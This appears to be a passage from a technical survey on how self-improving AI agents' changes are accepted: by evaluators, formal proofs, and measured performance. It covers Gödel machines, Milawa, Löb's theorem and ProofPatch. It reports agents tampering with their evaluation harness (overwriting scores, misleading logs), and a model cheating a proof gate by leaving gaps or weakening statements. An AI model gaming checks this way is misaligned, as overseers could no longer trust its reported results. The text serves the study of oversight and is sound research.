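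The agent repairs exactly as many of the old 40 bugs as before, since its repair code is unchanged. Its percentage on the remaining 34 may rise, but it would also rise if the agent had dropped six sound tests that it failed. The gate can't use the new rule to justify adopting it, because an evaluator that approved everything would approve itself. The designers need evidence about the six tests, for example from a person who checks whether correct fixes fail them.

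This is why Wu and colleagues say that a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a change to the evaluator. Such a change needs its own argument that the new measurement is valid, and the system must carry over its account of the risk already taken. Scores from before and after the change also measure different things. If a repair rate rises from 55% on 40 bugs to 65% on 34, the agent may not have changed, because 22 repairs out of 40 is 55% and 22 out of 34 is about 65%.

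Whoever approves the change also has to be independent of the agent. Zhu and Wang describe a candidate with several approvals under different names, all from certifiers that the candidate controls. Their protocol counts approvals by who controls the certifier, and it requires any new root of authority to be granted from outside the agent's line of descent. Both implementations of their prototype returned the expected decision in all 32 registered cases. The prototype didn't verify callers' identities, which a deployed version would have to do. The protocol also can't establish whether an independent evaluator has judged well.

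Some systems let part of the evaluation evolve. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent and gives an early signal before the full benchmark runs.

### How often harness edits break the rules

Node 114 was a single case in a small experiment. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar edits in the published runs of five systems. They define harness tampering as a change to the harness that raises measured performance without a matching gain in ability, or that breaks a condition the harness ought to meet. In their opening example, two lines of a large, mostly harmless edit replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

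The audit classifies each case by where it occurs and what it breaks. The location is one of five functions of the harness: execution runs a version, evaluation turns its output into scores, selection decides which versions to keep, recording stores the results, and propagation carries versions or memory into later iterations. Seven obligations cover what can go wrong:

- A measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it.
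- A record must match the event it describes.
- A computation or decision must follow the set procedure.
- An action must stay within its permissions.
- Protected files and data must remain intact.
- Each result must carry the right source and version.
- No required item may be missing.

The saved 1.0 is a failure of recording that breaks the second obligation. The scheme is based only on the code before and after the change, so a case can count as tampering even if nobody intended it and the agent gained nothing.

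Real runs have no verified labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted tampered edits, each with a harmless counterpart, in recorded changes and tested how well language models could find the tampered ones. They then chose GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, to audit the real runs.

| System | What it changes | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs, written as code | 84.6% | 1.12 |
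| HyperAgents | An agent and the procedure that modifies it | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | A coding agent's own code | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, but not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | Workflows of model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The table shows how often Luna flagged suspected cheating, which doesn't establish that the DGM cheated in 63% of its iterations. On the planted cases, Luna found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each, it would report at least one false finding about 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may look less suspicious than the planted harmless ones, and Luna also misses real cases, so the true rates could be lower or higher. The researchers checked only a sample of the findings by hand.

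The types of finding differ between systems. Evaluation accounts for 59% of findings in HyperAgents, while recording accounts for 30% in the DGM. Because HyperAgents ran with a fixed outer evaluation, some of its findings may concern checks that the agents built for their own use. A false score from such a check can't directly change the official result, but it can mislead the agent about what to modify next.

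Many findings also stayed in the code. The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM, and some dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. This is unsurprising given the DGM's archive rule, which checks that a child works and can still edit code. An agent with a misleading log can pass both checks.

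## Accepting a change by formal proof

A score can mislead when it is based on a log the agent wrote. A formal proof is much harder to fake, because a small program can check every step regardless of who wrote it. But for most edits that agents make to themselves today, nobody knows of a theorem that is both provable and worth proving.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a sequence of statements. Each statement either is an axiom, which the proof system accepts from the start, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker compares each step with the rules.

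The checker needs very little understanding to do this. Suppose someone has proved "A or B" and needs "B or A", in a logic with no rule for swapping the two sides. The logic does have the axiom "not A or A", and a rule called cut: from "A or B" and "not A or C", conclude "B or C". Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give this derivation:

1. A or B (already proved)
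2. Not A or A (axiom)
3. B or A (cut, applied to lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C)

To accept line 3, the checker only has to match symbols against the rule's pattern, but whoever wrote the proof had to think of line 2. A prover that could choose among ten moves at each step would face 10^20 possible sequences of twenty steps, while the checker reads only the twenty steps it receives.

A gate can therefore leave the search for a proof to an unreliable system. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a language model chooses which lemma to prove and writes a candidate proof. If the proof fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Only the core of Coq, an established proof checker, determines whether a proof is correct.

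Operating systems can use the same arrangement. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker inside the Linux kernel for small programs that arrive with a proof certificate. Keel's developers also proved in Lean that any certificate the checker accepts establishes the required condition.

### The Gödel machine's axioms and proof searcher

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, put a proof gate inside the agent. The machine's initial program, p, has two parts that run in parallel. One part interacts with the environment using any ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning. The other searches for proofs that rewriting p would be worthwhile.

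The machine lives for T time steps, and its usual goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the machine's entire memory, including its code, and Env is the state of the environment. The environment follows a probability distribution μ, which the machine may be able to narrow down only to a set of possible distributions.

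Before the machine starts, its designers give it axioms of several kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One might state that the pointer to the current instruction increases by one at each step unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms specify which inputs count as reward and what computation costs.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond. They can be as weak as "some computable distribution" or can describe the world completely.
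- Initial-state axioms describe p itself. This isn't circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms define u.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. They can affect a proof or trigger a rewrite only through six instructions:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
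- *apply-rule* derives a new theorem from two earlier ones, and interrupts the proof technique if the rule doesn't fit.
- *delete-theorem* frees memory.
- *set-switchprog* selects a piece of code, the switchprog, as the proposed rewrite.
- *state2theorem* reads part of the machine's memory and records its contents as a theorem. Sometimes the fastest way to learn what a program outputs is to run it.
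- *check* tests whether the latest theorem permits the rewrite.

No instruction can insert an arbitrary line, so every proof is valid by construction and the machine doesn't need a separate checker.

The searcher gives more time to techniques with higher prior probability, which are usually shorter. In phase i, it runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20.

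Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best technique would need alone. But the constant is on the order of 1/P(w), which is about 10^30 for a technique of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities. He answers that the machine can also rewrite its searcher, once it has proved that a faster one is worth having. The original, slow searcher still has to find the first such proof.

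### The theorem that permits a rewrite

The machine may run the proposed rewrite only after it proves a target theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0, and ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The formula means that expected utility is higher if the machine switches to running the switchprog at time t₁ than if it keeps running p.

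The theorem refers to a particular future moment because checking and switching take time. When *check* finds a target theorem, it does the following:

1. It works out whether it can set the switchbit before t₁. If not, it abandons the attempt.
2. It changes the switchbit from 0 to 1, which no other instruction can do.
3. It waits until the clock has passed t₁.
4. It transfers control to the switchprog, which may overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher.

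This design has almost no protected layer: the machine can change everything except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It can even replace its utility function and its target theorem if it first proves that the new ones are better according to the old utility function. Designers of the systems described earlier had to keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. The proof requirement is supposed to make that unnecessary here.

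### What "globally optimal" means

A greedy gate compares a candidate with the incumbent as it is now, whereas the target theorem compares switching now with everything p would go on to do if it kept searching, including any better rewrites it would find later.

Suppose p would earn 100 over its remaining life if it never changed, and a proposed rewrite would raise this to 105. A greedy gate would accept the rewrite. But suppose that p, left to continue, would soon find a different rewrite that brings its total to 120. The target theorem is then false, because it requires 105 to be greater than 120. The machine can't prove it if its axioms are true.

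By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the machine rewrites itself, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine can accept a temporary loss. In one of his examples, it spends 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware because it has proved that this will bring more reward overall.

The proof of optimality takes only a paragraph because the target theorem already contains most of the conclusion. The target theorem is harder to prove, since the searcher must prove something about everything it might otherwise find. The proof can still be easy if, for example, a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install. The machine can then prove that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility. A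 rewrite that changes how the machine searches may not allow such a simple argument.

Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then accepts any rewrite that it can prove will not make things worse, so some accepted rewrites may bring no improvement.

"Global" is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available resources and the initial searcher. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true for the result to hold for the actual machine. A rewrite with no proof doesn't count, however good it is. Moser and colleagues showed that any sound proof gate misses infinitely many improvements. A real Gödel machine would also miss those whose proofs it lacked the time or memory to find.

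Proofs still have an advantage over tests because a Gödel machine has only one life and can't repeat its trials. To measure directly how much reward a policy earns over a lifetime, the machine would have to follow that policy for its whole life. With a proof, it can predict that reward before adopting the policy.

### Milawa, a proof checker that replaces itself

A much narrower version of this idea works in practice. Milawa, described in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009), is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find and check proofs. It starts with a simple checker called Level 1, which accepts only the most basic steps. Milawa then replaces it with a series of more powerful checkers, each installed only after the current checker has accepted a proof that the new one is safe.

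The proof must establish a "fidelity claim". Simplified from the account by Davis and Myreen, it is:

For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is a Level 1 proof with the same conclusion.

The new checker can accept shorter proofs, but only of conclusions that Level 1 could also prove at greater length. The claim always refers to Level 1, even when the incumbent is Level 7. This prevents the drift that can happen when a gate compares each version only with the one before.

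Milawa has eleven levels. Level 2 adds 26 rules, including one that turns "A or B" into "B or A" in a single step. Level 11 can apply whole sequences of proof-finding methods as a single step. The intermediate levels are necessary because proofs made of basic steps are enormous. The proof that Level 2 is safe involves 4,188 theorems and fills 1.7 gigabytes. A direct Level 2 proof that the entire prover is safe was still too large to construct.

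Davis and Myreen show the benefit by proving the same theorem about Milawa's evaluator at each level. The table shows four of the levels, with proof size in millions of conses, the linked pairs that the programming language Lisp uses to store data.

| Level | Proof size | Time to build (seconds) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed after using over 25 GB | – | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 6,238 | 31,451 |
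| 7 | 222 | 768 | 1,874 |
| 11 | 27 | 8 | 163 |

Checking took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11, and it took longer than building at every level. Checking can still be the easy part, because the building times in the table cover only writing out a proof whose plan people had already worked out. They leave out the time people spent finding that plan.

The chain of replacements is only as trustworthy as Level 1 and the software that runs it. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to verify both. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows that logic, and that a purpose-built Lisp system, made up of 8,200 lines of machine code, runs the kernel correctly. Together, these results show that Milawa will never prove a false statement, whichever replacement checkers it has accepted.

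That conclusion still depends on the processor, the operating system, a few hundred lines of unverified start-up code and HOL4 itself. Having a prover verify itself wouldn't remove the dependence on the prover because, as *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out, a bug in the prover could let it "prove" that it has no bug.

The fidelity claim also doesn't show that a new checker is any better, only that it introduces no false theorems. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install but useless. Milawa's gate leaves people to judge usefulness. They chose what to add at each level by studying which steps made proofs long, and they confirmed the gains with measurements like those in the table.

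Even this limited guarantee depends on unusually good conditions. Milawa's logic can define exactly what a valid proof is, and each checker is a function in that logic, so Milawa can prove theorems about it. Whether a checker is correct does not depend on users or chance. A learning agent, by contrast, has to do well on tasks that nobody has fully described, using a model whose behaviour nobody can derive from its weights.

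### A faster routine and a new line in the prompt

The bug-fixing agent shows how much this depends on the kind of edit. Suppose it writes several patches for each bug and compares every pair, and its harness calculates how many comparisons to expect. For n patches, the old routine adds 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1). The agent proposes calculating n(n − 1)/2 instead. For five patches, both give 10.

A short proof covers every possible n:

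1. For n = 0, both routines give 0.
2. Suppose they agree for some n. With one more patch, the old routine adds n to its total and gets n(n − 1)/2 + n, which equals (n + 1)n/2. The new formula gives the same result for n + 1 patches.

The new routine is therefore correct whenever the old one was. It also needs only three arithmetic operations, while the old one needs more as n grows. If the utility function rewards saved time, the change is provably useful as long as it saves more time than it takes to make.

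The proof assumes the computer can store numbers of any size. With 64-bit unsigned whole numbers, n(n − 1) becomes too large to store once n exceeds about 4.3 billion, while the old routine still works there. A complete proof would need hardware axioms like the Gödel machine's, or a stated limit on n.

For the line "Before you report a fix, rerun the test that failed," the useful theorem would be that adding it raises the agent's expected repair rate on future bugs. The language model is a finite program on known hardware, so in principle someone could formalise how it computes. They could even run both versions on the 40 test bugs, with the random choices fixed, and record as a theorem that the candidate fixed 24 and the incumbent 22, but that theorem would only restate the measurement.

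A proof that covered bugs nobody has run the agent on would need an argument that derives the model's behaviour from its weights, and axioms about which bugs users will report, and nobody has either. It is easy to prove other facts about the edit, such as that it keeps the prompt under 500 words or changes no other file, but these don't show that the edit helps.

Schmidhuber anticipates the objection that formal proof makes no sense in an uncertain world. He replies that designers can add the standard axioms of probability, and that the machine learning literature is full of proofs about random environments. He is right, but the axioms of probability don't specify how likely a given bug is to appear next month. A designer could add the axiom that rerunning tests raises the repair rate, and the proof would then be very short, but the gate would be relying on the designer's opinion.

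Where the axioms describe the world well, useful proofs can be easy. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's initial program needs a very long set-up phase, but pressing a lever in its environment always brings the greatest reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever. Schmidhuber acknowledges that people usually can't tell in advance whether a program has provable improvements, and he proposes letting the machine look for them.

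### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) addressed how to build a Gödel machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. In a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said he had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, variables and record of active function calls. On an ordinary desktop computer, the program had about 50 million opportunities per second to pause and do so. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

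The proof gate was unfinished. He was still encoding a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, which the machine would need to reason about its own code. He didn't know how well automated theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that contained the prover. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, was another possible obstacle.

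Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could simply program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He expected growing AI systems to need occasional tests and corrections from people. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still described the Gödel machine as a theoretical idea.

### Proofs in recent agent systems

Recent systems use machine-checked proofs mainly to limit what a change can do. Even this use is at an early stage. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as one of four open research directions.

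*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon written in Lean, which is also a programming language. An agent can extend its own tools by writing a Lean program. For example, if it often searches a project for comments marked "TODO", it can turn the search into a program that becomes a tool the next time the agent starts.

Before L3M offers the tool, it checks the program's type, a formal label that lists every kind of action the program may take. The TODO counter's type lists only reading files, so the program would fail the check if it also tried to fetch a web page. L3M then makes sure that the agent already has permission for everything on the list, so a new tool can give the agent new abilities without widening its permissions. The developers have also proved theorems about L3M's own checks, including one that an agent can't create a second agent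 with wider permissions than its own. A change to L3M that breaks a proved property won't build.

Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only individual checks. They rely on argument and tests to claim that the checks together fully confine a malicious program. Nothing in L3M proves that a new tool is useful, and the developers report no measured gain from self-improvement. For prompt changes, L3M instead lets an agent edit its own copy of a shared set of instructions, but only a person can publish the new version for other agents.

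Developers can also prove a checker correct once, so that individual updates don't need their own proofs. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) takes this approach to changes in the rules that govern an agent's execution. Its Lean proofs show that the checker matches a formal definition of safe execution, and that every successful rule update corresponds to an answer the checker accepted. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that an agent can't bypass its gate, but the proof is about a model of the system, so the guarantee also depends on how closely the running code follows that model.

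*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses formal proof to check an agent's theorems, not its changes to itself. The agent rewrites its own tools and its procedure for proving theorems, and Lean checks every theorem it claims to have proved. This prevents the agent from raising its benchmark score with an invalid proof, but that score is still the evidence that a change to the agent's code is an improvement.

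## What a proof leaves open

A change can have a valid proof and still be bad. The new version may use proofs to make its own later decisions, and the old version may be unable to show that those proofs are reliable. The axioms may misdescribe the computer or its surroundings. The theorem may also be true but irrelevant to whether the change is good.

### Why an agent can't vouch for an equally strong successor

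Some changes replace the part of an agent that makes its later decisions. Before approving such a change, the current agent needs a reason to expect good decisions from its successor, but it can't work out all those decisions in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The current agent therefore has to argue in general terms, for example that the successor's actions will be safe because it acts only when it has proved an action safe.

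That argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. Suppose both versions use the same proof system T, and write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". The assumption is then □φ → φ, for every statement φ. Anyone who relies on T accepts this informally. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove it only for statements that T can prove anyway:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof works for any T that includes basic arithmetic. It uses a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then φ". L is built with the same kind of self-reference as the candidate that runs the gate on itself. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

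1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can reproduce.
2. L and "T proves L" together give φ. So if T proves L, it proves φ as well. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is just what L states, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 1, T proves □L, and by step 3 it proves φ.

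Let φ be "0 = 1". If T contained the general principle, it would prove that 0 = 1 and could then prove anything.

Restricting the principle to statements about safety doesn't help. If T can prove "if the successor proves that action a is safe, then a is safe" for every action a, then by Löb's theorem T already proves that every action is safe, including deleting the user's files. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works this out for an agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The agent takes another action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If T could prove that the successor's proofs of this kind are always right, T would also prove that every available action is at least as good as the fallback.

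An agent that leaves the principle out avoids this, but with only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't complete the proof it needs to accept an obviously harmless rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The obstacle also gives some protection. In an example that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent limited to ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button.

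### Ways round the obstacle

One way for an agent to approve successors by proof is to use a stack of proof systems. The lowest, T₀, is ZFC, and each system above it (T₁, T₂ and so on) adds the principle that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. The stack is consistent under standard assumptions, but the agent can justify only seven such rewrites before it reaches T₀.

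Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next one is right, but only about statements that something holds at every time step, where a computer could check each step. An agent that moves along the sequence never runs out of systems. One statement of this form is that, for every t, the agent has not destroyed the world up to time t. A comparison of total rewards also has this form if later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate all the quantities involved.

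Another way is to replace proofs with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't block an agent that reasons probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. But avoiding the Löb obstacle doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fallenstein and Soares point to an earlier system that avoided it by using probabilities and still ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

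Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In the long run, a reasoner that follows it comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later consider a statement likely, it considers the statement likely now. That is close to the trust that a proof-based agent can't establish. But the result holds in the limit, with no practical bound on how long it takes, and the method doesn't include a rule for accepting rewrites.

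### What Milawa and the Gödel machine need to prove

Milawa replaces its own proof checker without meeting the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because it never has to prove that its theorems are true. Its fidelity claim is that anything the new checker accepts also has a Level 1 proof (□_new φ → □₁ φ). Both sides of this claim are about which proofs exist, and Löb's theorem restricts only claims that conclude φ itself. The reasons to believe Level 1's theorems come from outside Milawa, from the people who examined its rules and the separate verification in HOL4.

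An agent's designers can use the same arrangement. If they put the checker and the required theorem in the protected layer, every successor has to submit its changes to the same gate, so the incumbent doesn't need to show that the successor will judge those changes well. The obstacle therefore matters most for an agent that is allowed to replace its gate, such as the Gödel machine.

Schmidhuber argues that the machine need only prove one switch useful at a time, because a switch's utility already includes the effects of all the later changes it leads to. A switch that set up a harmful one later would have lower utility, and the machine couldn't prove it worthwhile. This is his answer to a related worry, that the target theorem covers only the first switch and later ones could do damage.

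That reply explains why the machine won't accept a bad switch, provided its axioms are true. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether it can accept many good ones. To adopt a slightly modified proof searcher, a Gödel machine has to prove that the modified version will earn at least as much as the current one would. The natural argument is that the modified version will also make only rewrites it has proved useful, but this argument again depends on its theorems being true. In the terms used for gates, the machine may be sound but very incomplete.

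Some switches avoid the difficulty. In the earlier example of the lever that always brings the greatest reward, the machine can delete its proof searcher and press the lever forever, so it doesn't need to trust any later proofs. Nobody has shown how many of the rewrites a designer would want are like this.

### When the axioms are wrong

Even with successor trust settled, a theorem covers only the world its axioms describe. Suppose the bug-fixing agent proves that a new version never writes outside the project folder. The proof uses a model of the file system in which folders contain only files and other folders. Real file systems also allow symbolic links, which redirect to another location. If the project contains a link called "backup" that leads to the user's home folder, the new version can write to "project/backup" and overwrite the user's documents, even though the theorem is still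 true of the model.

A proof therefore can't make anyone more confident in a change than they are in the model. Let M be the claim that the model is right in every respect the proof uses. The proof shows that the harm it rules out has probability zero if M is true, which leaves:

P(harm) = P(harm | M is false) × P(M is false) ≤ P(M is false)

If engineers are 98% sure their file-system model is correct, the proof by itself limits the risk to 2%. A longer or more careful proof from the same axioms wouldn't lower that limit.

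A false axiom can make even a strict gate accept any rewrite. The Gödel machine may record its observations as theorems. Suppose one of its axioms is that a certain input is always 0, and one day the input is 1. The machine can then derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for any rewrite.

Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an unlikely outcome doesn't refute them. He also expects realistic machines to need to describe their own hardware with probabilities, since hardware makes errors and no theorem about it is certain. Fallenstein and Soares's model assigns a probability to the boundary between agent and environment breaking down, in which case the agent's next step no longer follows from its inputs and policy. This is better than leaving such events out, but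 someone still has to choose the probability.

The wider dispute over proof-based safety is largely about this gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes that an AI system should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm, so the model doesn't have to predict everything exactly.

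Writing down a proof's assumptions is useful because other people can then challenge them. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the file-system model has no links in it. A designer can also make the model allow any arrangement of files and links, so that a proof would cover them all, although fewer useful programs would pass.

Critics doubt that such models are possible where they matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most involve things like human biology and behaviour, which nobody can model precisely enough to support a strong proof. The critics currently have the stronger case on claims that broad. For example, a proof that an AI system will never help cause a pandemic would need axioms about people, cells and laboratories that nobody can write.

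They are less convincing about claims that stay close to the code. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about an agent's source code. Some programming languages let a running program change the meaning of its own code, which makes it hard to prove anything about the program in advance. In the recent *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that people can again prove properties of the whole self-modifying system if each modification has to carry a proof. A gate for harness edits mostly needs theorems of this kind, and the axioms behind them describe a programming language and an operating system. Those descriptions can be wrong, as the symbolic link shows, but engineers can test and correct them.

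### An empty list is sorted

A theorem proved from true axioms can still be useless if the specification requires too little. Suppose the bug-fixing agent may replace the routine that sorts bug reports by number, as long as it proves that the output is always in ascending order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof takes only one line, because an empty list has no items that could be out of order.

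Adding requirements removes the useless programs one at a time. Here the input is 3, 1, 2.

| What the specification requires of the output | A program that satisfies it can return |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | an empty list |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also only numbers that occur in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Also each number exactly as often as in the input | only 1, 2, 3 |

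The last specification fully determines the output, but it doesn't limit the running time. A program could satisfy it by trying one order after another until it finds one that is ascending. For 20 reports, it might have to check more than 10^18 orders.

A specification can also fail because its conditions can never be met. A theorem about lists that have both fewer than three items and more than five is true of any program, since no such list exists.

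Sorting is an easy case because programmers have long known how to specify it completely. Most parts of an agent have no established specification, so a person or, increasingly, a language model has to write the statement to be proved. Lean accepts any well-formed statement, whether or not it expresses what its author meant. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) cites a test in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of the 227 translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% kept the original meaning, so about a third of those that compiled were wrong.

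### Locking a statement in place

ProofPatch is a tool that keeps reviewed statements from changing unnoticed. A person reads a formal statement next to its informal version, accepts or rejects it, and can then lock it. After that, a gate compares every edit with the locked version and blocks any that changes the statement.

Comparing the text of a statement isn't enough, because its meaning can change while its text stays the same. In one of the tool's examples, a file contains several theorems about a function, clamp, that moves a number into the range between a lower and an upper limit. Someone then rewrites clamp to apply the two limits in the opposite order. The result changes only when the lower limit is above the upper one. With a lower limit of 5, an upper limit of 0 and an input of 7, the old function returned 5 and the new one returns 0. Every proof in the file still works, and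 no theorem's text has changed.

ProofPatch catches this because it compares statements after Lean has expanded their notation and follows every definition they depend on. Che and colleagues tried it on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of files in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, treating all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions as if someone had reviewed them. For 118 theorems, the statement or something it relied on had changed. Comparing only the text of the statements missed 78 of those.

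The researchers also tested whether a language model could get a forbidden change past the gate. In 144 of the 344 runs, the model (Qwen3.5-122B) only had to supply a missing proof. In the other 200, the researchers had altered a theorem, usually to make it false, then locked it and asked the model to prove it. The model could cheat in two ways, by changing the statement or by leaving in "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts where a proof is missing.

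| Result on altered theorems | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that forbade giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the file unchanged | 78 | 25 |
| Returned a file that didn't compile | 6 | 55 |
| Proved a statement that was still true | 11 | 12 |
| Changed the statement or left a gap | 5 | 8 |

In four of the five cases under the ordinary prompt, the model left the gap in. In the fifth, it put back a condition that the researchers had removed. This made the theorem true again, but weaker than the one it had to prove. When the model was forbidden to give up, it produced many more broken files but only a few more that violated the rules.

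Only 13 offending files tested the gate in 344 runs, and it refused them all. If each had an independent chance of slipping past, 13 refusals in a row would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a gate that misses about one in five. The gate's design is a better reason for confidence. It accepts a locked statement only if the new version has the same fingerprint as the old one, or if Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, confirms that the two are equivalent by definition. It also rejects any locked theorem that rests on a forbidden axiom, which is how it detects "sorry". A fault in the kernel could still defeat the gate. And one model with at most three rounds of feedback tests a gate much less severely than a self-modifying agent would over hundreds of proposals.

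Locking a statement preserves it whether or not it says what its author meant. To help reviewers find unfaithful statements, ProofPatch searches for counterexamples and contradictory conditions. On 1,527 statements labelled by people, these checks flagged 47 as unfaithful, 45 of them correctly, according to the labels. But the checks found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which nobody can detect without knowing what the author meant. A language model used as a judge did much better overall, with 84.5% of its verdicts correct. But of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful, only 40 were actually unfaithful.

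### From the proof to the statement

A reliable checker makes it very hard to pass the gate with a false proof, but a proposer that also writes the theorem can pass much more easily by choosing a weak one. Suppose the bug-fixing agent submits 100 edits with strong theorems and proves five, then submits another 100 with weak theorems and proves 60. The gate accepts 65 edits, 60 of which have theorems that guarantee very little. A proposer that learns from accepted edits will then mostly learn to write weak theorems, even though every accepted proof is valid.

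Designers can prevent that by writing the specification themselves and locking it, together with the definitions it uses and the list of permitted axioms. The proposer then supplies only the code and the proof. This is practical for a rule about file access, because one statement can apply to every edit.

Once the statement is locked, changes can still exploit whatever it leaves out, such as running time or symbolic links. A specification is a proxy, so performance on the true objective can fall even when every change passes, as in the chain of updates by Moser and colleagues. An agent that never writes to a file also obeys the file-access rule perfectly, and only a run on a few real bugs would show that it no longer fixes any.

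## Accepting a change by measured performance

Testing on a few real bugs is enough to show that an agent has stopped fixing anything. Most edits have much smaller effects, if any, so a gate that relies on measurement has to distinguish small gains from luck. It can do this fairly well for one candidate at a time, but detecting small gains takes far more than 40 tasks.

### How a greedy gate accepts noise

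When two equally good versions differ on eight of the 40 bugs, the candidate wins five or more of those eight in 93 of the 256 equally likely patterns, which gives the earlier figure of 36%. At that rate, twenty worthless edits would produce about seven false commits.

Testing on more bugs doesn't lower this figure. According to *Masked Erosion* (2026), a greedy gate accepts a candidate identical to the incumbent with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance that their totals tie. With eight disagreements, π is 27%. With 40, it is 13%, so the gate accepts about 44% of the time. A larger sample helps the gate reject edits that do real damage, but the chance that it accepts an edit with no effect approaches 50%.

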